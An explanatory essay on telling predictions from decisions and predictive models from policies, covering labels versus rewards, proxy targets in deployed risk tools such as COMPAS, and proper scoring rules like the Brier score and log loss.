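# Telling a prediction from a decision, and a predictive model from a policy

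## What predictive models and policies are

A predictive model is a system that people judge by how well its outputs match what turns out to be true. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and people judge it by the results of those actions. The difference is clear in most work in statistics and machine learning, but it can be hard to tell which of the two produced a single output, such as a probability, a curve, a steering angle or a chatbot's reply.

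A predictive model does the same job as a weather forecaster. On Monday evening she gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday. By midnight on Tuesday the rain gauge shows whether it rained, and anyone can check that against her forecast. One day reveals little, since a 70% chance of rain leaves room for a dry day, but a few hundred such days give a fair picture of her skill. The observed fact is called the ground truth, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as "Reality". In the glossary's example, a model predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, and the ground truth is whether the student did. When a dataset stores that fact next to the information the model works from, engineers call it the label. In a rainfall dataset, the label might be the amount of rain that fell over a certain period.

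A next-word predictor does the same job with text. It receives the beginning of a sentence, say "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom lives at", and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Labeling the examples takes almost no work, because the existing text already contains the next word. Engineers hide that word, let the model assign probabilities, and then reveal the word. Large language models begin their training this way.

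A chess program is a policy. It receives a position and returns a move, and people judge it by whether it wins, not by comparing its moves with a measurement. A thermostat is a very simple policy. It turns the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and the household judges it by whether the room stays comfortable. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a policy as a mapping from the perceived states of an environment to actions, and says the mapping may be a lookup table or may involve a long search. So something can be a policy without looking ahead or wanting anything.

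Many policies are trained on a reward, a number assigned to the system's own output or its consequences. Training adjusts the system to increase that number. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward carries less information than a label because it grades only what the system did, without identifying the right answer, so the system has to find better moves by trying them. A policy can also exist without any reward, as with the thermostat, where someone chose the two temperatures.

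### A match with the facts, and a good result

Being right and doing well usually go together, which is one reason people confuse them, but the most accurate output can still lead to a bad result. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the middle of a wide road. Engineers have recordings of many drivers, half of whom steered 10 degrees to the left of it and half 10 degrees to the right. They want a system that outputs one steering angle, and they score it by the squared difference between its angle and the recorded one. An output of 10 degrees left is exactly right half the time and 20 degrees off the other half, so its average penalty is (0 + 400) / 2 = 200. An output of zero, straight ahead, is always 10 degrees off, so its average penalty is 100. By this score, straight ahead matches the recordings best, but a car steered that way would hit the lorry.

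In *Physical AI*, a survey of machine learning for robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that a squared-error score favours the mean of the demonstrated movements and can therefore average trajectories that should not be combined. Zero degrees is a perfect estimate of the average recorded steering angle but a disastrous angle to steer at, so whether it is a good output depends on what someone means to use it for.

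In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws a similar contrast between a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches the observations, and its value, which is how much it benefits decision makers. A forecast of no rain in the Sahara tomorrow has excellent quality but very little value. Value depends on how people use a forecast, but a forecast with high value is still a prediction and not a policy.

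### A bell curve and a car

Two cases bring out the difficulty better than the tidy examples above.

In the first, someone hands over a sheet of paper with a bell curve on it and says that it is a prediction. The horizontal axis is labelled "height of adults". The curve peaks at 170 centimetres, and about two-thirds of the area under it lies between 160 and 180. In *Predictions*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, a prediction always refers to an event that could have more than one outcome, such as next Sunday's game. The curve assigns probabilities to ranges of values, as a prediction might, but the sheet doesn't name an event. The same curve could summarise measurements that a health survey took last year or express somebody's uncertainty about the height of the next adult to walk through the door.

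In the second case, a van pulls out in front of a car, and the car swerves and avoids it. A passenger says that the car predicted the collision. The remark is reasonable, because the car would probably have hit the van if it had held its course, and something in the car responded to that danger before any contact. But no collision took place, so there is no event to compare with the supposed prediction. An onlooker could see only the wheels turn, which is an action, and the passenger can't easily tell whether a prediction led to it.

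People do say that cars predict collisions. In late December 2016, a dashcam video from a Dutch highway was seen around the world. Fortune (2016) described rapid beeping inside a moving Tesla before a car ahead rear-ended an SUV, which flipped over. The tweet that spread the video said that nobody could predict the accident "but the radar did". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, retweeted the video, and the World Economic Forum published *Watch as this intelligent car predicts a collision before it even happens* (2017). Robohub's *No, a Tesla didn't predict an accident and brake for it* (2017) disputed the claim. It said that the Tesla braked about 1.4 seconds before the impact and that the press was wrong to infer that the car had foreseen two other cars colliding.

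Everyone in that dispute had watched the same braking, but they disagreed about what had caused it, which a dashcam does not record. The Dutch video is also the easier case, because a crash did follow and a prediction of it could have been correct, whereas no crash follows when the car swerves.

### How the two get mixed up

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Google's glossary defines "prediction" as "A model's output". This is convenient shorthand for engineers, who seldom need to separate the cases, but it counts a chatbot's joke and a chess program's move as predictions. "Label" is also ambiguous. For Sutton and Barto, the label in supervised learning (learning from examples that come with answers) specifies the correct action for the system to take. That action is often naming a category, but it can also be turning the wheel to the angle a human driver chose. "It predicts the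 label" can therefore describe a system that forecasts the weather or one that copies a driver.

The same network can be used as a predictive model or as a policy without any change inside it. Suppose a network in a car outputs the number 0.7. If the designers read it as the probability that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, they can check it against what pedestrians did on many such occasions. If they connect it to the brakes, so that 0.7 means seventy per cent of full braking force, it is an action, and they check whether the car stopped in time without throwing the passengers about.

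Gao and colleagues base their account of robot systems on the distinction between predictive models, which predict changes of state, and policies, which select actions. They write that this distinction "depends on the output and its use, rather than the model architecture". One of the systems they review, UWM, is a single network that can do both. It generates video and robot movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, with a separate noise setting for each. When the network receives a clean sequence of movements and removes the noise from the video, it predicts what would follow if the robot moved that way. When the future video contains only noise and the network removes the noise from the movements instead, it outputs a movement for the robot to make. The same learned parameters produce both the prediction and the action. Another of their examples, GR-1, learns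 to output future video frames as well as actions, but the robot needs only the actions in operation.

The functional distinction is a definition, not an experimental finding, so it should be judged by how well it sorts cases. It sorts most cases well, but it relies on two criteria, the output and its use, which can give different answers. The survey mainly applies the first, classing a future position of a cup as a prediction and a command to a robot arm as an action. But suppose a traffic researcher builds a model that outputs steering angles to predict how a human driver will steer at a junction. Those outputs look like commands, but they are predictions while the researcher only compares them with the angles drivers actually chose, and they become actions if they are sent to a car's steering column. In such cases, we have to classify the output by its use. The survey's own terminology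 also blurs the distinction, since it classes methods that output movement commands as "direct action prediction".

Loose use of the word "predict" sounds most natural in chess, where people say that a program "predicts" the best move. This can mean different things. The program might estimate which move a strong human would play, which can be checked against a database of games. It might estimate the chance of winning from a position, which can be tested over thousands of games. Or it might pick a move and play it. A single program can estimate how well each available move would turn out and then play the one with the highest estimate. Sutton and Barto describe values, the long-run worth of positions, as predictions of rewards. In that sense the program does make predictions, but playing a move is a further step, which is hidden when the move itself is called a prediction.

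### Why it matters which one it is

Evaluating a prediction requires different evidence from evaluating an action. One can check whether a prediction is accurate without knowing what anybody wants, but judging how good an action is requires that knowledge.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish prediction from steering, their word for choosing actions to bring about a preferred outcome. Any competent system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will come to expect blue, grey or night-dark, and never plaid. Good predictors with the same information tend towards the same answers because they are predicting the same sky. Steering also depends on preferences, so two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and give opposite orders.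 In another of their examples, Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Alice has chosen badly and Bob has chosen well, but the pizza alone doesn't show this without knowing what each of them wanted.

They also appeal to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it combined probabilities with a utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome relative to the others. Facts can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utility function is, because it is a free choice. The two authors grant that no real mind is as efficient as the theorem requires, so the theorem supports the division between beliefs and aims without proving that any actual system keeps them separate. Their book goes on to draw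 alarming conclusions about artificial intelligence, but the point about evidence does not depend on them.

This contrast between actions and predictions needs two qualifications. First, some of what makes an action good is common to nearly every goal. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an instructor can teach someone to drive without asking where they hope to go. Second, accuracy is independent of goals only once people have fixed what the prediction is about and how to score it, and their interests usually guide both choices. A farmer and an airport manager care about different weather. But once the farmer has asked about rainfall on her field and chosen a scoring rule, the gauge reading determines the forecast's score, even for a neighbour who is hoping for drought.

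The car has no equivalent of the gauge. Suppose it swerved to miss the van, put two wheels in a ditch and bent an axle. Most people would call that a good swerve, but not if the car had done it to miss a plastic bag. If it had done it to miss a dog, people would disagree about how much a dog is worth compared with an axle, and no measurement of the road would settle that.

### The order of the questions

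The best first step in judging an output is to identify the observation that would settle it, because without one the output can't be scored. If there is such an observation, the next step is to choose a score that gives a forecaster no incentive to report probabilities other than the ones she believes. The sheet of heights is a good example on which to try both steps.

The car example takes longer to analyze. We have to separate any forecast from the action the car based on it, then address the objection that the decision to swerve was itself a kind of prediction, namely that swerving would turn out best. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they describe. A public forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money and make it fail. We have to consider this effect before we finally judge a forecaster's accuracy, because a forecaster who can influence the outcome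 can be right with little foresight.

The last questions to ask are what the system's training rewarded and how the system behaves when someone changes its situation. These are harder to answer because they require access to the system, or at least the chance to experiment on it, whereas the earlier questions often require only the output and some knowledge of what people did with it. Some outputs will remain hard to classify even after all these questions have been answered.

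## Finding the observation that would settle an output

The first test is to name the observation that would show an output right or wrong. To do this for "70% chance of rain tomorrow", we need to know where the rain has to fall, when tomorrow starts and whether a few drops count. The US National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (2007) gives these details for the service's forecasts. A forecast of a 30% chance of showers for Tuesday means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Eastern Standard Time.

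### What a usable label needs

A usable label needs a stated target, a time or population the claim covers, a way to observe the value, and a value that doesn't depend on what the forecaster wants.

People often misread the target of a forecast. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* warns against confusing the chance of rain at a point with the chance of rain over some part of an area. If a shower wets only a city's northern suburbs and misses the airport, it counts as rain for a forecast about anywhere in the city but not for a forecast about the airport. Claims about groups need similar care, because nobody can check "four per cent of these loans will default" without a list of the loans and a closing date.

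Even a carefully worded target can turn out to be unobservable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,499 forecasting questions about events in late 2025. An expert checked a random 100 and found three that nobody could settle. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources for the other two didn't publish the figures. Metaculus, a forecasting site whose questions are written by people, has annulled about 8% of its questions.

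Non-events can be especially hard to observe. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so a lack of news reports is good evidence that it hasn't. But one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists, and such additions may never make the news. The automated checkers got this question wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened.

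The last requirement, independence from the forecaster's wishes, allows the forecaster to want an outcome and help bring it about. A runner who predicts that she will finish a marathon in under four hours wants to be right and can run faster to make her prediction come true. Her prediction still has a good label because a clock measures her time. The prediction "The race will go well" has no such label if she alone decides afterwards what counts as going well.

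An observation settles a probability by allowing someone to score it, not by proving the number right. *What is a “Good” Prediction?*, an essay on judging forecasts, points out that what happened does not reveal how probable it was. If the chance of rain is 70% on each of 100 independent days, the number of rainy days will fall between 61 and 79 about 19 times in 20, so even 100 days are barely enough to distinguish a forecaster who always says 70% from one who always says 60%.

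### Instructions and projections

A navigation app tells a driver to turn left and shows an arrival time of 14:10. She can check the arrival time against a clock when she gets there. She might turn left and meet a traffic jam, or turn right and find a quicker road, but whether the instruction was wrong depends on where she is going and whether she minds paying a toll. "Turn left" can also be a prediction, like the traffic researcher's steering angles, if a passenger says it as a guess about what the car in front will do. Whoever offers an output has to say in advance whether it is a prediction or a decision, because almost any output can be compared with something afterwards.

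The target of a climate projection includes a condition, which is that emissions follow a given path. The glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will evolve from a particular starting state. It defines a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of emissions or concentrations, and the scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology that may not come true. Temperature measurements in 2050 can settle a prediction for that year, but they can settle a projection only if emissions have roughly followed the assumed path. Otherwise the projection has the same problem as the collision that the car avoided. If the world cuts emissions faster than the scenario assumed and then warms less than projected, that doesn't show the projection was wrong.

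### Whether a prediction has to concern the future

The next word in an old text, hidden from the model, passes the test easily because the engineers can look it up and their preferences don't change it. But if the text is a novel from 1890, some people would refuse to call the model's output a prediction, because the word was in print long before anyone built the model. The Latin roots of "prediction" mean "said beforehand", which could be before the event or before the check.

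In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) defend predictions about the past, which they call retrodictions, and argue that historians already make them, often without noticing. At least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped mattering in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. British and American archives later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them. Gill and colleagues want historians to write down what they expect to find, and how confident they are, before they open a file. This is often practical, because the UK National Archives holds back many government documents for twenty years, and historians tend to know which ones. But if a war has destroyed the records, there may be no observation left that could settle what happened.

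Philosophers of science have also moved away from defining predictions by timing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called an empirical consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. *State of the field*, a review of the debate about novel predictions, describes a looser usage, in which a theory can predict measurements published years earlier if the scientists did not take them into account when they built it.

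The opposing usage is closer to everyday speech. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* takes prediction to mean "correctly forecasting the future" and contrasts it with being right only about the past. This stricter usage makes practical sense because nobody can look up an event that hasn't happened. An economist who explains the last recession may have adjusted the theory until it fitted, and a language model may be recalling the word because the 1890 novel was in its training data.

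But a future date is only a convenient way to make sure the forecaster doesn't know the answer, and there are other ways. One model that Bosse and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, came out near the end of 2025, after some of the events in their questions had probably happened. They gave it evidence gathered in October and put the October date in its instructions. Its forecasts are a fair test as long as its training data didn't contain the answers. So it seems better to define a prediction by what the forecaster could have known than by when the event took place. The date still matters for incentives, because no forecaster can change a word printed in 1890.

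### Copying an expert or finding the right answer

A diagnosis usually concerns the present, so the patient already has the illness when the doctor names it. Choosing the label to check a diagnosis against is harder. Suppose a program looks at a scan and outputs "no disease". Its designers could compare this with what a specialist wrote about the same scan, or they could wait to see whether the patient fell ill.

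Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, explain why it matters whether a program learns from specialists' labels or from the later course of the disease. Some patterns in medical images may be signs of disease that a computer can detect and specialists can't. The specialists will have marked those images healthy, so a program trained to match them will learn to call them healthy too. Labels based on the later course of the disease avoid this problem, but treatment affects that course. For example, one algorithm for predicting hospital readmission learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because hospitals had been more likely to put them in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk.

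Wang and colleagues draw the same contrast in college admissions. One model learns from admissions officers' past decisions to reproduce their judgement. Another predicts each applicant's grades at the end of the first year. Both might rank the same applicants, but a reader would check the first ranking against the officers' files and the second against the students' later grades.

A recommended chess move is harder still to settle. If the target is the move a grandmaster played in this position, the record of the game settles it, but if the target is the move that wins, the label may be impossible to obtain. Computers have worked out the result of best play for positions with seven or fewer pieces and stored it in tables, so anyone can look up whether a move wins. Nobody can do this for a typical crowded position in the middle of a game. A position may also have several winning moves, or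 none.

An output can match one target and miss the other. If the grandmaster blundered, a program that outputs the blunder is right about what the grandmaster played and wrong about what wins. Someone who asks for a recommendation may want neither the grandmaster's move nor the winning one. A coach might recommend that a beginner pass up a brilliant sacrifice for a solid move that the beginner will know how to follow up. How good that advice is depends on what the beginner wants from the game, so no record or table contains a label for it.

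### Why a reward is not a label

Neither winning the game nor the reward for winning proves that the move was right. The opponent may have blundered ten moves later, and even if the win was deserved, another move might have been better.

One way to tell a label from a reward is to try using it to score an output that the system never produced. A rain gauge reading of 4 millimetres is a label, because you can use it to score any forecast of rainfall at that place on that day, even one made up afterwards. If a reader gives a limerick three stars out of five, the rating is a reward, because someone would have to read a different limerick to score it.

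A reward and a label can carry the same information when there are only two possible answers. If a system has to say "rain" or "dry" and gets a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, a 0 for "rain" reveals that the day was dry. When there are thousands of possible next words, a 0 rules out only one of them. The same number can also be both a reward and a label. If a reader gives a limerick three stars, that rating is a reward for the system that wrote it and a label for a second system that predicts the reader's ratings.

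### When something else stands in for the target

Developers often want to predict something about people that is clearly defined but that nobody can observe directly, so they train and test on a substitute. Wang and colleagues call what developers want to predict the "construct" and the substitute the "target variable". Their leading example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use before trial. The construct is the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so the developers use arrests.

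Suppose that in each of two districts, 20 out of every 100 released defendants commit another crime within two years. Police in the first district arrest half of them, and police in the second arrest a quarter, so the re-arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model that outputs those rates matches the records perfectly, but anyone who reads them as chances of reoffending will think the first district's defendants are twice as dangerous. More arrest records won't reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that real arrest data are probably biased in this way against Black people, partly because of over-policing.

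Wang and colleagues found such substitutes in all eight of the deployed systems they examined closely. Five of them are below.

| System | What the developers want to predict | What they use instead |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years |
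| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
| Facebook's suicide prediction tool | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as being at high risk |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |

For ImpactPro, cost can be a poor measure of illness, because a patient who can't get to a doctor may cost very little and be very ill. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues that found this problem in the system. Facebook's tool has a different weakness. Its substitute is another assessment, so its output can match every assessment and repeat every error in them.

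Wang and colleagues conclude from this and six other objections that people should treat such systems as illegitimate unless the developers can justify them. The problem of substitutes alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They accept that constructs can rarely be observed directly, and even a rain gauge reading is a substitute for the rainfall on the ground around it. But gauge readings are unlikely to be biased towards one neighbourhood, whereas arrest records may well be. They also note that social scientists mostly use substitutes to study groups, while these systems use them to make decisions about individuals, for whom an error can mean a night in jail. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats the issue as one of validity, the social scientists' term for whether a measure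 captures what it is meant to. It proposes questions to help people decide whether a prediction task is legitimate and the data suitable.

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by explicitly predicting the substitute itself. For example, one question from Bosse and colleagues is whether measles cases reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention will reach 2,000 in 2025. The agency's count settles that, even if some infections go unreported. Similarly, the developers of COMPAS could present its output as the chance of a re-arrest or a missed court date. Anyone with the court and police records could check it, but a judge would still have to decide how much an arrest reveals about crime.

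## Choosing a score that rewards honest probabilities

The most obvious way to score a forecaster, by the probability she gave to what actually happened, rewards her for overstating her confidence. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and her employer pays her that score in pounds. If she reports 0.8, she earns 80p when it rains and 20p when it doesn't, so she expects 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = £0.68 on average. If she reports 1, she earns £1 when it rains and nothing when it doesn't, so she expects £0.80, or 12p more, for claiming a certainty she doesn't have. In general, she expects to earn 0.2 + 0.6r pounds for reporting a probability r, so her expected pay increases as her report approaches 1.

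The 80% example comes from *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, where Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training a program on this kind of score. (They print 0.64 for the honest report, which leaves out the 0.04 from dry days, but the omission doesn't change their conclusion.) At first they let the program output any numbers, and it learns to give every possibility an enormous one. When they require the numbers to add up to 100%, it puts all 100% on the answer it rates most likely, so anyone reading its output couldn't tell a 55% guess from a near certainty.

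### What makes a score proper

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believed, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed another in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory that grew out of this work. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better, though some authors treat it as a reward.

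S(p, q) is the average penalty for reporting probabilities p when the outcomes occur with probabilities q. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are q expects to do best by reporting q. If q is instead how often the outcomes actually happen, nobody can expect to do better over many forecasts than someone who reports those frequencies.

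A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose the employer counts mistakes, with a penalty of 1 if the outcome the forecaster reported as less likely happens and 0 otherwise. If she believes the chance of rain is 80%, her expected penalty is 0.2 whether she reports 0.51, 0.8 or 1, so an honest report does no worse than the other two but no better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives this rule, the zero-one loss, as a prominent example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper.

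Good's rule, log loss, is strictly proper. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who gave it 0.8 pays 0.22 and one who gave it 0.1 pays 2.30. For an event with probability q and a report of p, the expected penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Adding and subtracting the same terms in q splits this into two parts:

[−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

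The left-hand bracket is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how uncertain the event is. It doesn't contain p, so the forecast can't change it. The right-hand bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The negative of the divergence is q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is therefore at most (p − q) + ((1 − p) − (1 − q)) = 0. The divergence is zero only at p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. Our forecaster's expected log loss is 0.500 if she reports 0.8 and 0.545 if she reports 0.9. If she reports 1, it is infinite, because the penalty on a dry day would be minus the logarithm of zero.

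The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Again, one part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the other is zero only at p = q. Our forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 0.8, 0.17 if she reports 0.9, and 0.20 if she reports 1. If the employer switches to either rule, she no longer has a reason to exaggerate.

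The part that the forecast can't change depends on how much the forecaster knows. In a town where it rains on half of all days, suppose Ann gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Ben says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so (p − q)² is zero for both. But Ann's average Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Checking calibration alone would not distinguish them, although Ben's forecasts are far more useful for planning a picnic.

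There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a theorem in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, shows how to construct them. For a yes-or-no event, the construction starts with any smooth curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that bends downwards throughout, like an arch. A forecast of p is scored using the straight line that touches the arch at p. The line's height at 1 is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the penalty if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is the line's height at q. The line touches the arch only at p and is above it everywhere else, so the expected penalty is lowest when p = q, where it equals the height of the arch. The arch q(1 − q) produces the Brier score, and the entropy curve produces log loss.

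### What singles out log loss

With so many proper rules available, people have looked for further reasons to pick one. Log loss has two special properties.

Log loss is local: the penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. This matters when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a blue sky, 50% to grey and nothing to black, and another gives 48% to blue, 26% to grey and 26% to black. If the sky turns out blue, the first forecaster gets the lower penalty under log loss, 0.69 against 0.73. The second gets the lower penalty under the Brier score, 0.41 against 0.50, because that score adds up the squared gaps for all three colours and she spread her mistaken probability more evenly. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects to scores under which a forecaster can do worse after giving more probability to the truth,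 and recommends always including log loss in an evaluation. Gneiting and Raftery report that José-Miguel Bernardo proved in 1979 that, for continuous quantities and under some regularity conditions, log loss is the only proper local rule, apart from rescaled versions and added terms that no forecaster can influence.

Bernardo thought that a score for judging a scientist's conclusions should be local, meaning that it should depend only on the probability placed close to the true value. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable, and they note that atmospheric scientists have proposed scores that give credit for near misses. If 4 millimetres of rain fell, a forecast concentrated on 5 millimetres seems better than one concentrated on 50, but log loss scores them the same if both gave the same tiny probability to 4.

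Log loss also adds up when someone splits a question into parts. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 0.9 to dry ground. Her probability for "blue and dry" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the day turns out blue and dry, her loss is 0.223 for the sky and 0.105 for the ground. These add up to 0.328, her loss on the combined question, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Her total loss is therefore the same whether her employer asks one large question or two small ones, as long as her answer about the ground takes the sky into account.

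The Brier score lacks this property. If she also thinks that a grey sky would certainly mean wet ground, the four combinations get probabilities of 0.72, 0.08, 0 and 0.20. The squared gaps for all possible answers add up to 0.125 for the combined question but 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 for the two separate ones, so the employer could change her mark by combining or splitting the questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that log loss is the only rule that both rewards true probabilities and gives the same total however someone divides the question, so, roughly speaking, there is "only one really good way" to evaluate predictions. Adding up is useful when a forecast covers a long sequence, such as all the words on a page, but other rules also add up in more limited ways. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a family of rules, studied by Matthew Parry, that scores a forecast of several quantities as a sum with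 one term per quantity. They also cite separate sets of axioms that lead to log loss, to the Brier score and to the spherical score. A uniqueness proof can therefore support any of the three, and the choice between them depends on which axioms someone finds attractive.

### When two proper scores disagree

A small example disproves the stronger claim that there is one good way to evaluate forecasters. Nine of ten events happen, and each of three forecasters gives a single probability for all ten.

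| Probability given every time | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.55 |

The forecaster who said 0.9 does best under both rules, as she should, since the events happened 90% of the time. The forecaster who said 0.999 comes second under the Brier score, well ahead of the one who said 0.6, but last under log loss.

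The one event that didn't happen explains this result. The 0.999 forecaster's Brier score for that event is almost the maximum of 1, but her nine near-perfect scores make up for it. Log loss has no maximum. Hers for the same event is 6.9, against 0.92 for the 0.6 forecaster, and her nine good results don't make up the difference.

A betting example shows why the logarithm is less arbitrary than it looks. Each forecaster starts with £100 and, before every event, bets all her money, dividing it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her probabilities. The winning side pays back double the stake. Each event that happens multiplies the 0.6 forecaster's money by 1.2, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.8, so she has about £413 after the ten events. The 0.999 forecaster nearly doubles her money nine times but loses 99.8% of it once, which leaves her with £101. The 0.9 forecaster ends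 with £3,967. Log loss ranks the three in the same order because it measures how fast money grows under such betting, an interpretation that Du discusses. The 0.999 forecaster is therefore the worst of the three for someone whose losses compound.

More data wouldn't remove the disagreement. The averages would be the same for ten thousand events if nine thousand of them happened. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

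Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, works out which errors each rule penalises less. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the reported probability and q the true one, so it penalises an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. If the true chance is 0.8, reports of 0.7 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of 0.17. Their expected log losses are 0.526 and 0.545, so under log loss it is better to err towards uncertainty. Machete proves that the two rules can therefore rank the same reports differently. For example, a report of 0.89 is closer to 0.8 than a report of 0.7 is, and it scores better under the Brier score, but 0.7 scores better under log loss. The spherical score, by contrast, favours the more confident error.

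In practice, the rules often rank forecasts similarly. Machete cites a study of British inflation forecasts in which three rules ranked the Bank of England's forecasts and a survey of outside forecasters in much the same way, but also cites a study by Eric Bickel in which the Brier, log and spherical scores ranked competing forecasts differently. The choice of rule matters most when forecasters make different kinds of mistake, for instance when one is overconfident and another is too cautious.

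When choosing a scoring rule, it helps to look at how people use forecasts. Suppose a farmer can protect her crop from frost for £20, and an unprotected crop would lose £100 in a frost. She should protect it whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. If the true chance is 5%, a forecast of 15% still leads her to the right decision, because both are below her threshold. Another farmer, with more expensive covers, might have a threshold of 60%. One can score a forecaster by adding up the money that their errors would cost each farmer.

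Gneiting and Raftery explain that proper scores for yes-or-no events correspond to different ways of weighting such thresholds. If every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, the total is the Brier score, up to a constant factor. If the weight on a threshold t is 1/(t(1 − t)), the total is log loss. This weighting makes a threshold of 1% count about 25 times as much as one of 50%, so log loss suits people who act on very small or very large probabilities.

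*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice of a scoring rule as a value judgement about how different two probabilities are. Under log loss, 0.01 and 0.001 are far apart, while under a quadratic rule such as the Brier score they are nearly the same. That tenfold difference in the chance of a flood matters a great deal to an engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall, but the same difference in the chance of rain doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) also recommends fitting the score to the task, and suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log loss.

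This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim but leaves much of their contrast between prediction and steering intact. Every strictly proper rule gives the true probabilities the lowest expected penalty, so forecasters who keep improving still move toward the same answers. If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, she scores no worse under any of these weightings. But when each does better at some thresholds, the facts alone don't determine which forecaster is better. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter more, which is the kind of question about goals that predictions were supposed to avoid. That decision has to come before the results are in, or else someone could pick the rule that favors a particular forecaster.

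### Whether a score makes something a prediction

Predictions can be scored precisely, but being scorable doesn't make an output a prediction, because people can attach a number to any output. They do this whenever they reward a chess program or rate a limerick. Some of these numbers are also clear and objective, such as the result of a chess game.

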